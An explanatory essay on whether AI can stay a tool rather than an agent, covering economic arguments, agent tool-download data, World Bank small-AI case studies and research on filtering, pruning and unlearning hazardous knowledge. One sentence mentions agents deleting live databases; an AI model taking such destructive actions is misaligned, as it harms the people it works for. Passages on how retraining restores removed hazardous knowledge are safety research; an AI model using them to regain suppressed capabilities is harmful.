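Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed in 2012 that even a system with general intelligence could remain a tool. He was criticising the Singularity Institute, a research group that studied dangers from AI and, in his view, assumed that any such system would be an agent. His model was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, which the driver is free to reject (Karnofsky 2012, *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*).

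In Karnofsky's account, a tool and an agent both start by calculating which action would best achieve some aim, given the data they have. The tool then explains the result to a person, whereas the agent carries out the action. If a programmer can write the first step separately, nobody has to add the agent's second step. Some people told Karnofsky that developers would build agents anyway, to gain power before their rivals did. He replied that anyone so reckless would also ignore theories about how to make agents safe, and that the answer was security measures to stop unsafe launches. His argument was about how to respond to the incentive to build agents, which remained in place.

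The best-known case that tool AIs would lose to agents is *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the pseudonymous writer Gwern. It begins with economics. Having a person approve each action takes time, and that time matters more as the AI gets faster. If an AI works on a task for five minutes and a person checks the work for another five, making the AI ten times faster reduces the total from ten minutes to 5.5, and checking now takes 91% of it. Even an instantaneous AI could only halve the original time. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. A company that removed the person could go much faster, and a competitor that kept one would fall behind.

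Gwern's chess example suggests that keeping a person involved may eventually make the results worse as well as slower. In "advanced chess", people play with help from computer programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the programs to catch blunders. Later, the programs did most of the playing and people chose among their suggestions. From about 2007, players increasingly lost because of human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

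Chess has exact rules and a clear winner, whereas in a hospital or a court, a person also takes legal responsibility for the decision, and a wrong action can do far more harm than a delay. Gwern accepted that regulation and fear of rare disasters could slow the adoption of agents, but expected the pressure to adopt them to continue because customers want results, such as reaching a destination rather than just getting directions.

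Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. A system that can choose its actions can decide which data to learn from, how long to work on a question and when to look something up. For example, researchers who adjust a medical trial's design as results come in can often reach an answer with fewer patients than those who fix everything in advance. Gwern adds that an agent can always choose to only give advice, so given enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful, it should perform at least as well as a tool. This comparison ignores what happens when an agent acts wrongly. Stein mentions agents that have deleted live databases, which a system limited to giving advice could not have done by itself.

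The computer scientist Boaz Barak disagreed about where the intelligence comes from. *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”* (Barak, 2023) compared a language model to a forklift, which gives its driver great strength but has no plans of its own. Developers train such a model mainly to predict text from a fixed collection. This lets them adjust it an enormous number of times, whereas a system that learned by acting would have to wait for the results of each action. In the comments below his post, Barak estimated that prediction training took 99.9% of the computing behind a chatbot or a trading agent, with only a little further training and some instructions added afterward.

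The 99.9% figure describes models of 2023, and developers have since put a much larger share of their computing into reinforcement learning. Barak's distinction is still useful because it means one predictor can serve people and agents with many different aims. But he did not claim tools could bring the same economic benefits as agents, and he expected companies to build both. His account may even strengthen the commercial case for agents. If most of the money goes into the predictor, a company that already has one can turn it into an agent fairly cheaply.

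Companies have tried to build agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, attributes this to user demand and investor enthusiasm. The supplement quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who predicted in January 2025 that agents might "join the workforce" that year. Microsoft, Google and xAI also promoted agents. Such announcements are partly advertising, so what people install is better evidence.

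### What people connect to their agents

An agent interacts with the outside world through added software, which developers also call tools. A narrow-purpose tool might only look up tickets or send one kind of payment, while a general-purpose tool might control a web browser or a whole computer. Stein, of the UK AI Security Institute, collected 177,436 of these tools from public sources. All of them used the Model Context Protocol, the most common standard for connecting agents to other software.

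Between November 2024 and February 2026, general-purpose tools rose from 41% to 50% of downloads. Tools that change something, such as a file or a bank balance, rose from 27% to 65%, while the share of tools that only read or analyse information fell. Total monthly downloads grew from about 80,000 in January 2025 to 14 million in February 2026.

Developers kept making narrow tools. About 86% of the tools in the collection were narrow-purpose, and the general-purpose share of the packages containing the tools stayed at about 21%. But users downloaded the general-purpose ones much more often. Many of the appropriate technology movement's designs were also little used.

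The study does not directly test whether narrow models are losing to general ones, because almost all of these agents already run on general language models. A narrow tool only limits what such a model can reach. The download figures cover only 3,854 of the 19,388 packages, count installations rather than use, and leave out tools that a chatbot company connects for its customers. Software development accounted for about 90% of downloads, so the trend may mainly reflect programmers' habits. Stein used a language model to sort the tools into narrow and general, and human experts agreed with it 72% of the time. A rise of nine percentage points is therefore suggestive at best, though the shift toward tools that take action is larger and harder to dismiss.

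### RAND's Tool World and Agent World

If agents replaced human labour on a large scale, the economic gains could be much greater than if they only assisted people. In *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (2025), the RAND economist Tobias Sytsma tried to estimate the difference by comparing two extreme futures for an advanced economy between 2025 and 2045. In Tool World, narrow systems assist people but never replace them. In Agent World, general systems can do any job at least as well as a person, and companies can make more of them by buying more computing power.

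Both worlds use a standard equation for economic output:

**Y = K^0.35 × [A × (H + ωN)]^0.65**

Y is output, K is physical capital such as buildings and machines, A is the level of technology and H is the number of human workers. N is the number of AI agents, and ω is the number of human workers each agent can replace. In Tool World, N is zero, so labour grows only as fast as the population. If agents doubled the effective workforce and nothing else changed, output would rise by 57%, because 2 to the power of 0.65 is about 1.57.

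AI also affects research, which raises A. A researcher in Tool World produces 1.1 to 1.9 times as many ideas with AI as without it. An agent in Agent World does the work of 1 to 20 human researchers. Nobody knows the true values, so Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times with different combinations.

| Scenario | Average growth per year | Median growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| No further AI | 1.8% | 1.8% |
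| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% |

On average, the Agent World economy was about 3.6 times as large as the Tool World economy by 2045. A few runs with explosive growth pull this average up. After 20 years at Agent World's median growth rate, an economy would be only about 65% larger than one that grew at 2%. In about 2% of runs, Tool World grew faster because agents were inefficient and computing power was scarce.

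The gains also depended on the share of researchers who were agents. Economies where agents made up less than a quarter of researchers grew only slightly faster than Tool World, while those where they made up more than 90% eventually pulled far ahead. If that is right, a cautious mixture of tools and agents would give up most of the extra growth.

Much of the result follows from the assumptions. Sytsma acknowledges that Tool World grows slowly because he defined it as dependent on the human population. He also assumed that agents would be safe and that the economy would adjust to them without unemployment or political conflict. The model has no explicit limit on electricity. It also understates the gains from narrow AI in Tool World, because assistive systems there can raise output only by helping researchers. This leaves out the direct gain when one helps a nurse see more patients or a farmer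 save a crop.

The comparison also can't isolate the value of breadth, because Agent World differs from Tool World in autonomy and the ability to replace workers as well as in breadth. Millions of people use general chatbots that only advise them, and these fit neither description. The 3.6-fold difference is best read as a rough upper estimate of what a society might lose by forgoing fully autonomous general AI, if that AI turned out to be safe.

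Sytsma also calculated how much Tool World's other benefits, such as safety, would have to be worth to make up for its slower growth. Through 2045, the figure was between 1.2 and 2.8 times one year's output, depending on how much a government disliked risk. It is this low because most of the extra growth comes late and the calculation gives less weight to distant gains. Sytsma considered the figure a low bar if the alternative included a risk of human extinction. When he assumed that the difference in growth would continue after 2045, the figure rose to between 2.4 and 7.7 times one year's output.

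A government might accept that trade, but a company has different incentives. By Sytsma's median estimate, making agents able to begin multiplying themselves one year sooner would be worth about 60% of a year's output. The first company to do it could hope to keep part of that as profit. If it waited for safety reasons, most of the benefit of waiting would go to other people, and a competitor could take its customers.

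## Where narrow and small AI systems are chosen

Many farmers, clinics, weather services and tax offices use AI systems that do only one thing, because a general model would need an internet connection they lack, cost too much at high volume or do the work no better. Some of these systems count as "small AI", the closest modern relative of appropriate technology. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* recommends small AI to developing countries, where about 2.2 billion people are offline.

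### What the World Bank means by small AI

The World Bank calls AI small if it can work where electricity, internet connections and good devices are scarce. Developers can use a language model with relatively few weights, or a model that does a single task, such as identifying a crop disease. They can also keep a large model in a data centre and let people reach it from a basic phone by text message or voice call. In every case, the model only has to be good enough for the task.

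Judging AI by how well it suits its surroundings is close to Willoughby's understanding of appropriate technology, but it gives little indication of how broad a system is. Two officials wrote in an earlier World Bank blog post, *Small AI, big impact*, that small AI runs on everyday smartphones or laptops and needs no massive infrastructure. Yet one of their examples was Rori, a mathematics tutor that depends on a large model in a data centre. The 2026 definition allows for such cases.

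When a model runs on the user's own equipment, its size determines what that equipment must be. The World Bank gives these rounded figures:

| Number of weights | Memory | Where the model can run | Connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 billion | 2–20 gigabytes | Phone or laptop | None |
| 10–100 billion | 20–200 gigabytes | One server | Local network |
| More than 100 billion | More than 200 gigabytes | Data centre | Constant internet |

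The figures come to about two bytes of memory per weight. At that rate, a model with 4 billion weights takes up 8 gigabytes, too much for many phones. If developers store each weight less precisely, in half a byte, the model needs only 2 gigabytes but may lose some accuracy. The boundaries in the table will move as compression and phones improve.

### Narrow applications that run on general models

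A person uses an application, and the model is the part of it that turns an input into an output. The World Bank compares the model to an engine and the application to a car. Four of the Bank's five main examples are applications with a limited purpose, but only two run on a narrow model.

| Application | Purpose | Model underneath | How people reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuru | Diagnoses crop diseases from photographs | Narrow | Phone, offline |
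| Cough Against TB | Screens for tuberculosis using coughs and reported symptoms | Narrow | Phone, offline |
| PROMPTS | Answers questions from pregnant women and new mothers in Kenya | General model adapted to Swahili and health | Text message |
| Rori | Teaches school mathematics | Large general model, with scripted lessons | Text message |
| Ask Viamo Anything | Answers spoken questions | Large general model | Voice call |

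People easily confuse Rori, the application, with the language models it uses. Rori is a tutor with a curriculum of 500 short lessons. A pupil who struggles with a question gets a hint and then a worked solution, while language models interpret what the pupil types. The running costs include fees for access to a language model. The United Nations University's *Small AI, Big Results* and the World Bank's blog post both describe Rori as "trained on" the lessons, which suggests a tiny model.

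A ministry that gives farmers Nuru does not need a general model to keep it working. If it gives pupils Rori, it depends on a company that could raise its prices or withdraw the model, and each new pupil adds to demand for general AI. PROMPTS is less vulnerable to such changes because its developer, the Kenyan non-profit Jacaranda Health, adapted Llama, a model whose weights Meta publishes, and can keep running its own copy whatever Meta does next. But Jacaranda still needed Meta to train a general model first.

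### What trials of small AI found

Nuru took years to become useful. Mrisho and colleagues tested it on 170 photographs of cassava leaves that ten experts had already diagnosed. The 2018 version got 40% right on average, compared with 49% for trained extension officers, and its score ranged from 30% to 54% depending on the phone. The 2020 version scored 65%, with little difference between phones. Researchers trained in cassava diseases scored 86%.

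The app was weakest on brown streak disease. In the field it detected the disease in only 21% of single leaves from infected plants, partly because some of those leaves showed no symptoms. When users checked six leaves per plant, it identified 73% of cases. The researchers measured diagnoses, not harvests, so they could not say whether farmers with the app lost fewer crops.

#### Screening for tuberculosis

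Cough Against TB has less evidence behind it. Its developer, the Indian non-profit Wadhwani AI, reports that the app has screened 289,777 people and flagged 37,802 of them, or 13%. The World Bank says the app correctly flags nine in ten people who have tuberculosis, but it cites the developer's website rather than a published trial.

The World Health Organization wants a test of this kind to flag at least 90% of people who have tuberculosis and to clear at least 70% of those who do not. Suppose 1,000 people take a test that just meets this target, and ten of them have the disease. The test flags nine of the ten, along with 297 healthy people. Only about 3% of the people flagged are ill, so each needs a laboratory test to confirm the result. The clinic runs 306 laboratory tests instead of 1,000, but misses one patient.

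Several cough tests appear to meet the target comfortably. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence for tuberculosis detection from cough sounds* (Sahoo, Sahoo and colleagues, 2026) combined seven studies and found that the tests flagged 91% of people with tuberculosis and cleared 89% of those without it. However, only one of the 14 studies in the full review tested its system in clinical practice, and most had a high risk of bias in how researchers chose the participants. Results can also vary greatly with the recordings. The Stop TB Partnership's *AI-Powered Cough Analysis and Monitoring* lists TBscreen as catching between 16% and 80% of cases, depending on the data set.

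Even cough screening no longer requires a model trained only for that task. *AI-enabled tuberculosis screening*, a 2025 study of 500 people, fine-tuned general speech models on coughs. The resulting system caught 90.3% of tuberculosis cases and cleared 73.1% of people without the disease, just meeting the target.

#### Advice for mothers and lessons for pupils

PROMPTS sends women advice and appointment reminders, and they can text questions back. *Impact evaluation of a digital health platform empowering Kenyan women* (Vatsa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 6,139 women at 40 health facilities, which were randomly assigned to offer the service or not. Women at facilities that offered it did slightly better on measures of knowledge, preparation for birth, routine care, newborn care and the care they received after birth, with gains of 0.06 to 0.09 standard deviations. A gain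 of 0.08 would move an average woman from the 50th to about the 53rd percentile. The researchers found no significant effect on whether women sought care for danger signs. All the results are based on the women's own reports.

The trial ran in 2021 and 2022, before PROMPTS had a large language model. Software sorted each message by topic and urgency, sent automated guidance in about 86% of cases and passed the rest to trained staff. In mid-2024, according to the news service Context, Jacaranda was still sending pre-written replies and was about to add its adapted version of Llama. The trial is therefore evidence for reminders and a narrow message-sorting system, although the World Bank cites it alongside the newer model. The adapted model can now respond to 70% of questions, according to Amazon's cloud business, AWS, but that figure does not measure the quality of the answers.

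The evidence for Rori comes from 11 schools in Ghana. Henkel, Horne-Robinson and colleagues (2024), in *Effective and Scalable Math Support*, randomly assigned five schools to use Rori for two half-hour sessions a week and six to continue as usual. Between February and August 2023, scores on a 35-question test rose by 5.13 points in the Rori schools and 2.12 in the others. The difference was 0.36 standard deviations, which the researchers compared to an extra year of learning. Rori cost about $5 per pupil.

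The researchers called their evaluation of Rori preliminary, and there are good reasons for caution. The pupils who used Rori also got an extra hour of mathematics a week, so some of the gain may have come from the extra practice. The statistical test treated all 477 pupils as independent, although the researchers randomised 11 schools rather than individual pupils, and pupils in the same school share teachers. About 30% of pupils in the Rori schools missed the final test, compared with 20% in the other schools, and those who missed it had started with lower scores.

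A later British trial tested a general model that Google had fine-tuned for teaching. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, the LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi (2025) studied 165 pupils in five secondary schools. Human tutors checked every message the model drafted and approved 76.4% with almost no changes. Pupils tutored by the supervised model did at least as well as those who chatted with human tutors. Because the tutors could rewrite the other messages, the result does not show how well the model would teach alone.

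These studies suggest that small AI can be useful. But none of them compared a narrow system with a general one doing the same job, so they are not evidence that a narrow model was the best choice.

### Narrow systems that failed outside the laboratory

Google developed a system that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic damage, which can lead to blindness. In 2019, *Deep learning versus human graders* compared the system with human graders on photographs from Thailand's national screening programme. All 25,326 photographs were clear enough to grade, so the study could not show what would happen when a nurse took an unclear one.

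For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues then observed and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics. The system rejected more than a fifth of the nurses' images because the lighting in the clinics differed from the lighting in its training data. Uploads took seconds in the laboratory but more than a minute in the clinics, which lengthened the queue. One clinic also lost its internet connection for two hours. Refusing to grade a poor photograph is safer than guessing, but it leaves the patient without a result. Like the improved stoves in Odisha, the system worked under test conditions that its users could not reproduce.

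A narrow task can also be too difficult for the available data. In Bangladesh, researchers used mobile phone records to find the poorest 21% of households for a cash transfer programme. Their model used more than 1,500 features of phone use but found only 32% of the poor households. A simpler model that used a survey of household possessions found 52%, and choosing at random would have found 21%. The World Bank reports that phone use had little connection with poverty among these households, and that some had no phone.

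These failures undermine the idea that a narrow purpose is enough to make AI suit local conditions. They do not show that a general model would have done better, since dim photographs and uninformative phone records would have caused trouble for almost any system.

### Weather and protein models

Narrow models have a stronger position in science. Conventional weather forecasting divides the atmosphere into a grid and solves equations for how air, heat and moisture move through it. This takes a supercomputer and must be repeated for each forecast. An AI forecasting model learns from decades of past weather how one state of the atmosphere tends to lead to the next. To look several days ahead, it makes a short forecast and uses that as the starting point for another. Training the model takes a lot of computing, but according to the World Bank, running it may require only a laptop.

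In February 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which supplies many national weather services, began running an AI model routinely alongside its conventional one. Google's Flood Hub, another narrow system, predicts extreme river floods without needing long records from local gauges, and 80 countries have free access to it. Forecasts can help even people who own no advanced equipment. The World Bank cites a study in Telangana, India, in which monsoon forecasts brought farmers benefits more than half as large as those from large irrigation schemes.

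General language models are poor substitutes for these systems, because training on text about the weather does not enable a model to calculate tomorrow's temperatures from millions of today's measurements. Forecasters also have an unusually good supply of training data, since each day's measurements show what earlier forecasts should have predicted. A general model can still help by explaining the forecast to a farmer in a local language.

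AlphaFold has similar advantages. It learned to predict protein shapes by training on structures that scientists had measured in laboratories, and new measurements provide a clear test of its predictions. A chatbot trained mainly on text has no comparable way to practice. But general agents may come to use narrow models like AlphaFold often, since Lee and colleagues found that agents can start operating biological tools. If agents learn to do the rest, scientists may use narrow models more than ever and rely on general AI to run them.

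### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are narrow but highly autonomous. Most still use specialised models, as Kerry and Mishra noted, and the task gives developers strong reasons to use them. A car has to react within a fraction of a second, so it cannot wait for a distant data centre. It has to combine images with data from radar and other sensors many times a second, which is unlike most chatbot work. Developers can also record a dangerous situation, replay it in a simulator and check whether a new version handles it better. Limiting the service to particular streets narrows the task further.

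Researchers have nevertheless tested general models for driving. In 2024 Waymo engineers built an experimental driving system on Gemini, Google's general model. It planned the car's movements well, but it could process only a few camera images at a time, could not use radar or laser measurements, and needed a lot of computing. Engineers may overcome these problems. They could also use a large general model during training and distil what it learned about roads into a smaller model for the car. The developer would then depend on general AI, even though the car would still do only one job.

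If policymakers favoured narrow AI because it seemed passive, they would treat a driverless car as safer than a general chatbot that only gives advice, even though the car can hit someone.

### Small models in companies and government offices

A company that needs software to sort thousands of emails, copy totals from invoices or remove names from customer records does not need it to do unrelated tasks, such as writing poems. The company can fine-tune a small language model, which usually has no more than about 10 billion weights, on its own examples. Such a model often begins as a general one and may keep some of its other abilities, so it is narrow partly because of how the company uses it.

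A specialised small model can beat a larger general one. The World Bank cites research on detecting hate speech on Nigerian Twitter, where a small, fine-tuned model outperformed a far bigger one. Local slang and mixtures of languages make this task hard for a model trained on few Nigerian posts. Regional models such as SEA-LION, for Southeast Asian languages, also sometimes outperform the largest global models in those languages, although SEA-LION is a general model.

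A company can send routine requests to a small model and difficult ones to a large model. Suppose the small model costs 0.1 cents per request and the large one 1 cent. If 80% of requests go to the small model, the average cost is 0.28 cents, which is 72% less than using the large model for everything. The saving disappears if the small model makes expensive mistakes or if staff spend too long deciding which requests are routine. The company also still has a reason to buy general AI, since it needs the large model for difficult requests.

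Many small businesses use a ready-made chatbot, which is simpler than setting up their own model. In a World Bank survey, about a fifth of firms with 5 to 19 employees in India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand used one, compared with a quarter of firms in the United States. A shop with a few questions about stock, advertising and accounts has too little work of any one kind to justify its own model.

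Governments are better customers for narrow systems because they make the same decisions many times and hold many records. The World Bank examined public contracts and found that in poorer countries, AI for internal administration was overwhelmingly predictive, meaning it estimated a risk or chose a category instead of producing text. Its researchers used GPT-5, a general model, to sort more than six million contracts.

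Some of these systems have clear results. In France, a system that searched aerial photographs for undeclared swimming pools recovered about €10 million in property taxes. After the government extended it nationwide and to other kinds of buildings, it brought in €40 million within two years, more than its estimated cost. In Sierra Leone, a system for managing medical supplies increased access to essential medicines by 19%. Kenya's courts use a system to assign more than 10,000 cases a year among more than 1,500 mediators, with court officers making the final decisions. In each case, officials had a well-defined task and could tell whether the system had helped.

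### Which advantages come from being narrow

Buyers in very different fields give similar reasons for choosing narrow systems. But most of these reasons concern the model's size and where it runs, so a small general model could offer the same benefits.

Offline use is the most obvious example. Nuru works without a signal because its model fits on a phone, but small general models now fit on phones too. A narrow purpose also doesn't guarantee offline use. The Thai eye-screening system needed a connection, and so does a version of the tuberculosis app that people can use by themselves. According to the terms of use for Wadhwani AI's *Cough for TB*, this version runs on servers, unlike the one for health workers.

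A model's speed and running costs also depend mainly on its size, whether it recognises one disease or answers questions on many subjects. A narrow purpose helps because it lets developers make the model smaller, which saves the most money when people use the system very often.

Control over data depends on who runs the model. A hospital that runs it on its own server can keep patients' records in the building, and a government can keep them in the country. Owning the model also protects a buyer from price rises. The World Bank warns that AI companies are selling below cost to win customers, so recent price cuts may not last. But the buyer has to pay for equipment, repairs and skilled staff. An open general model offers the same control, as PROMPTS shows.

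Being narrow does make a system easier to test, as Relins and Birks argued. Experts could agree on the right answer for each of Nuru's 170 test photographs, but to assess PROMPTS as thoroughly, researchers would need to decide what counts as a good reply to a huge range of questions. A reply might be medically correct but too vague to act on, or suitable for most women but dangerous for one. Fine-tuning a general model on health questions does not solve this problem if women can still ask it anything.

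A narrow model can also learn from data rarely used to train general models, such as atmospheric measurements, radar signals or a tax office's records. This may be its most lasting advantage, provided the data contain the information the task requires, which the phone records in Bangladesh did not.

### Niches that may last and niches that are shrinking

General models are quickly becoming smaller and cheaper. The World Bank reports that in 2022 a model needed 540 billion weights to be about as capable as the first version of ChatGPT, but by 2024 a model with 3.8 billion could match it. Over the same period, the price of a fixed amount of output at that level fell from about $20 to a few cents. This removes the main reason to choose a narrow system for buyers who only wanted something cheap or small.

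The table gives a tentative outlook for the uses described above.

| Use | Main advantage of a narrow system | Outlook |
|---|---|---|
| Weather forecasts and protein structures | Specialised data and clear tests | Likely to last, with general agents running some of the models |
| Driverless cars | Fast reactions, specialised sensors and extensive testing | Likely to last in the car, while general models help with development |
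| Tax inspection and medical supplies | The organisation's own records and measurable results | Fairly secure where the records are good |
| Crop diagnosis and cough screening | Offline use and tested accuracy | Offline advantage is shrinking, so accuracy will matter more |
| Sorting company documents | Low cost at high volume and control of data | Small models likely to last, but many will be general |
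| Tutoring and answering health questions | Low cost and local languages | General models already do much of the work |

Crop diagnosis is the hardest to predict. A farmer might prefer a general assistant on the same phone, because it could diagnose the plant and then answer questions about prices or fertiliser. Nuru would still be the better choice if it recognised the disease more reliably. A direct comparison on African farms, using the phones farmers own, could settle this for a particular model, but the result might change within a year.

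Demand for AI in African languages does not necessarily favor narrow systems. The largest models still perform far worse in these languages than in English or French, which gives local developers an opening. But these developers often adapt a general model, as Jacaranda did for Swahili. Companies may also neglect languages whose speakers have little money, which the World Bank cites as a reason for public support. The resulting applications could serve people well without increasing the share of AI that is narrow.

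Some narrow tools may last longer in medicine, because a hospital that has tested one on its own patients has a reason to keep it even when a newer general model looks better in demonstrations. This depends on the hospital continuing to test the tool. The narrow system used in the Thai clinics had good published results but could not grade many of the photographs the nurses took.

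## Whether a capable AI system can be kept narrow

A tutor like Rori is narrow only in what it offers pupils, because the language model underneath can still do many other things. Someone who wants narrow AI for safety needs a model that does one job well and lacks other abilities. Engineers can try to build one by training it from scratch on narrow data, leaving certain subjects out of broad training data, removing skills from a finished general model, or copying one skill into a smaller model. Even if they succeed, someone else can regain much of the missing breadth by connecting several narrow systems.

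### Training on narrow data alone

The most direct method is to collect examples of one task, train a new network on some of them and test its accuracy on the rest. This works very well in some fields. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, reached superhuman strength at Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself, starting only with the rules. Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026), in *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, cite it as evidence for specialisation, but note that developers must be able to turn the field into an environment with clear rules, define the target and check the results. This is possible for board games and formal proofs, but not for much of law, management and nursing.

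Another possible obstacle is that a network sometimes needs broad data to learn a narrow skill. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) demonstrated this with an artificial puzzle. Each example is a string of 64 ones and zeros, preceded by four switches. Each switch has its own four positions in the string, which the network has to discover. If one switch is on, the network must determine whether the number of ones in that switch's positions is odd or even. If all four are on, it must do the same for all 16 positions together. This harder problem was the narrow skill the researchers wanted the network to learn.

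None of the 40 networks trained on the hard problem alone had learned it after two billion examples. Of 40 networks trained on a mixture in which four-fifths of the examples were the easier, one-switch problems, 27 learned the hard problem, usually within 200 million examples.

The hard problem is difficult because a network that takes account of only 15 of the 16 positions does no better than guessing. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 positions from 64, but only 635,376 ways to choose four. A network does not try these one by one, but the difference gives an idea of how much easier it is to find the positions in groups of four. Michaud and colleagues suggest that the network's first layer learns the four small problems and its second layer combines the answers. Consistent with this, networks with only one such layer learned more slowly, and 19 of 40 succeeded.

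If legal or medical skills build on simpler ones in the same way, a company might have to train a contract-drafting system on much more than contracts. This would support Ngo's view that many tasks share underlying abilities. But the researchers call their puzzle "fairly contrived" and point out that driverless cars do not need to learn from a broad collection of text. The experiment shows that narrow data can be insufficient, but not how often this happens in practice.

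### Leaving subjects out of the training data

A developer can instead train a model on broad data but filter out a potentially dangerous subject. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran the fullest public test of this approach in *Deep Ignorance*. They wanted a language model with ordinary general knowledge but little knowledge of the biology that could help someone make a weapon.

The researchers first listed technical terms from about 24,000 papers on the unwanted subject. Documents with almost none of these terms, about 92% of the total, went straight into the training data. A small classifier then estimated whether each remaining document was about that subject. This filtering took less than 1% as much computing as training the model. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document flagged by the word list.

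They then trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on filtered data and some on unfiltered data. They measured the unwanted knowledge with an existing multiple-choice test. Always picking the longest answer on that test would score 46%, while random guessing among the four options would score 25%. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model judged each answer separately. On that version, the filtered models did about as well as random guessing. Filtering did not noticeably reduce their general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension.

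Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can train it further, and this sometimes restores a missing skill. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this retraining as models whose developers had suppressed the knowledge after the models had learned it. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. While pre-training a model on filtered data, they also repeatedly adjusted it to make it worse at medicine. For a model with a billion weights, restoring the lost knowledge then took more than 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone.

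When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models performed well. A model with access to a search engine could therefore make up for some of what its developers filtered out. The researchers also suspect that filtering works better for precise facts than for general tendencies, such as producing abusive text, which do not depend on a small set of documents.

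#### How accurately a filter can separate subjects

A filter that catches nearly all dangerous material also removes much harmless material. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the classifier from the *Deep Ignorance* experiments could catch 98% of the target documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were on the subject.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, reduced this waste by removing individual words and phrases instead of whole documents. They too used medicine as a substitute, and trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights. An unfiltered model would have needed less than one seven-thousandth of the computing to match their largest model in medicine. When they filtered whole documents, it would have needed about one-thirtieth. Both methods became more effective as the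 models grew.

The largest filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams and showed no noticeable loss in the humanities or in sciences unrelated to medicine. They did slightly worse in biology, which shares many terms and ideas with medicine. A developer who wants a model to do well in biology but not in medicine has to decide which of the shared material counts as medicine.

The filter itself was a successful narrow system, a classifier with 224 million weights that Rathi and Radford built to recognise medical text. It scored 0.856 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms, compared with 0.794 for a more general model with 395 million weights. But they used large general models to label its training examples, so it also depended on general AI.

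#### Filtering a model that is already specialised

Protein models are a useful comparison because they learn from protein sequences and have a narrower range than chatbots. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained such models with and without viral proteins. Larger models normally predict the effects of mutations better. When the researchers filtered out viral proteins, increasing model size produced only 36% of the usual improvement for viral proteins but 99% for other proteins. However, further training could restore most of the lost performance, so they recommended also controlling access to the models or the data.

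These models behaved differently from the networks that solved the switch puzzle. They needed viral data to become good at viral proteins, but that data did little to improve their performance on other proteins. So a narrow skill seems to depend more on broad data in some fields than in others.

None of these experiments shows that a developer could filter out everything except one subject. *Deep Ignorance* produced general models with a gap in their knowledge, and even its strictest filter removed only about 8% of the documents used in the main stage of training. A narrow legal model would have to do without most of the usual data. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) suggests that this could make the model worse. In its experiments on filters meant to remove low-quality text, models given enough computing power did best with no filter. Removing a subject is different from removing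 low-quality text, but the result is a reason not to assume that the discarded data would have been useless.

### Removing skills from a finished model

A company that already has a general model may prefer to cut it down. One method is pruning, or deleting parts of the network. An engineer switches off each neuron in turn, measures how much worse the model becomes at the target task, and deletes the neurons that matter least. Further training on the target task then repairs the damage.

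Pruning a network to keep one skill and remove another is difficult when the two share neurons. Michaud and colleagues tested this with networks that had learned two separate versions of their switch puzzle, trying to keep one and delete the other. In many networks the two skills shared neurons, so even when the researchers pruned as much as they could without losing the wanted skill, a little further training often restored some of the unwanted one. The amount of overlap varied greatly between networks that had learned the same tasks.

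The researchers got better results by reorganising a network before pruning it. They trained it further on the wanted skill while making it minimise:

**error on the wanted task + λ × total size of the neurons**

The size of a neuron is the square root of the sum of its squared weights, and λ sets how heavily training penalizes size. Training therefore shrinks a neuron toward zero if it contributes little to the wanted task. In the example the researchers describe in detail, they could then delete more of the network, and further training no longer recovered the unwanted skill.

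Language models were harder to separate. The researchers pruned a version of Meta's Llama with about a billion weights to specialise it in the programming language Python. After some further training, deleting parts at random worked about as well as deleting the parts that seemed least important for Python. This suggests that the model had no distinct set of Python neurons, or at least that their method could not find one. They did not test which other skills the pruned model had lost, so the experiment shows that pruning can make a specialised model smaller, but not that it makes the model narrow.

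#### Suppressing a subject without deleting it

In unlearning, developers train a finished model to perform badly on a chosen subject. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) tested one such method and found that further training reversed most of its effect. Unlearning can also damage the model's performance on neighbouring subjects. *Mark, Don't Erase* (Lee, Han and Yun, 2026) explains that hazardous knowledge and the legitimate expertise around it share vocabulary, concepts and chains of cause and effect.

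Their alternative leaves the knowledge in the model. During training, they put a marker beside hazardous sentences, and then taught the model to refuse hazardous questions unless the marker was present, which it isn't in normal use. The model kept 93% of its performance on a broad test of knowledge. This may make a chatbot safer to offer to the public, but it does not make the underlying model narrow, because the model has still learned to predict the answers it withholds.

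#### Building in parts that can be removed

Developers can also plan for removal before training starts. Shilov and colleagues trained a network on English Wikipedia, with a small part of it reserved for biology. When an article was clearly about biology, training changed only the reserved part, and afterwards they set that part's weights to zero. This struck a better balance than filtering the training data did between losing biology and keeping other knowledge, but training the rest of the model to the same level took about 6% more computation.

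The method also handles labelling mistakes better than filtering does. Once the reserved part has begun to specialise in biology, it tends to absorb what the model learns from biology articles that the classifier missed. With filtering, any article the classifier misses becomes ordinary training data.

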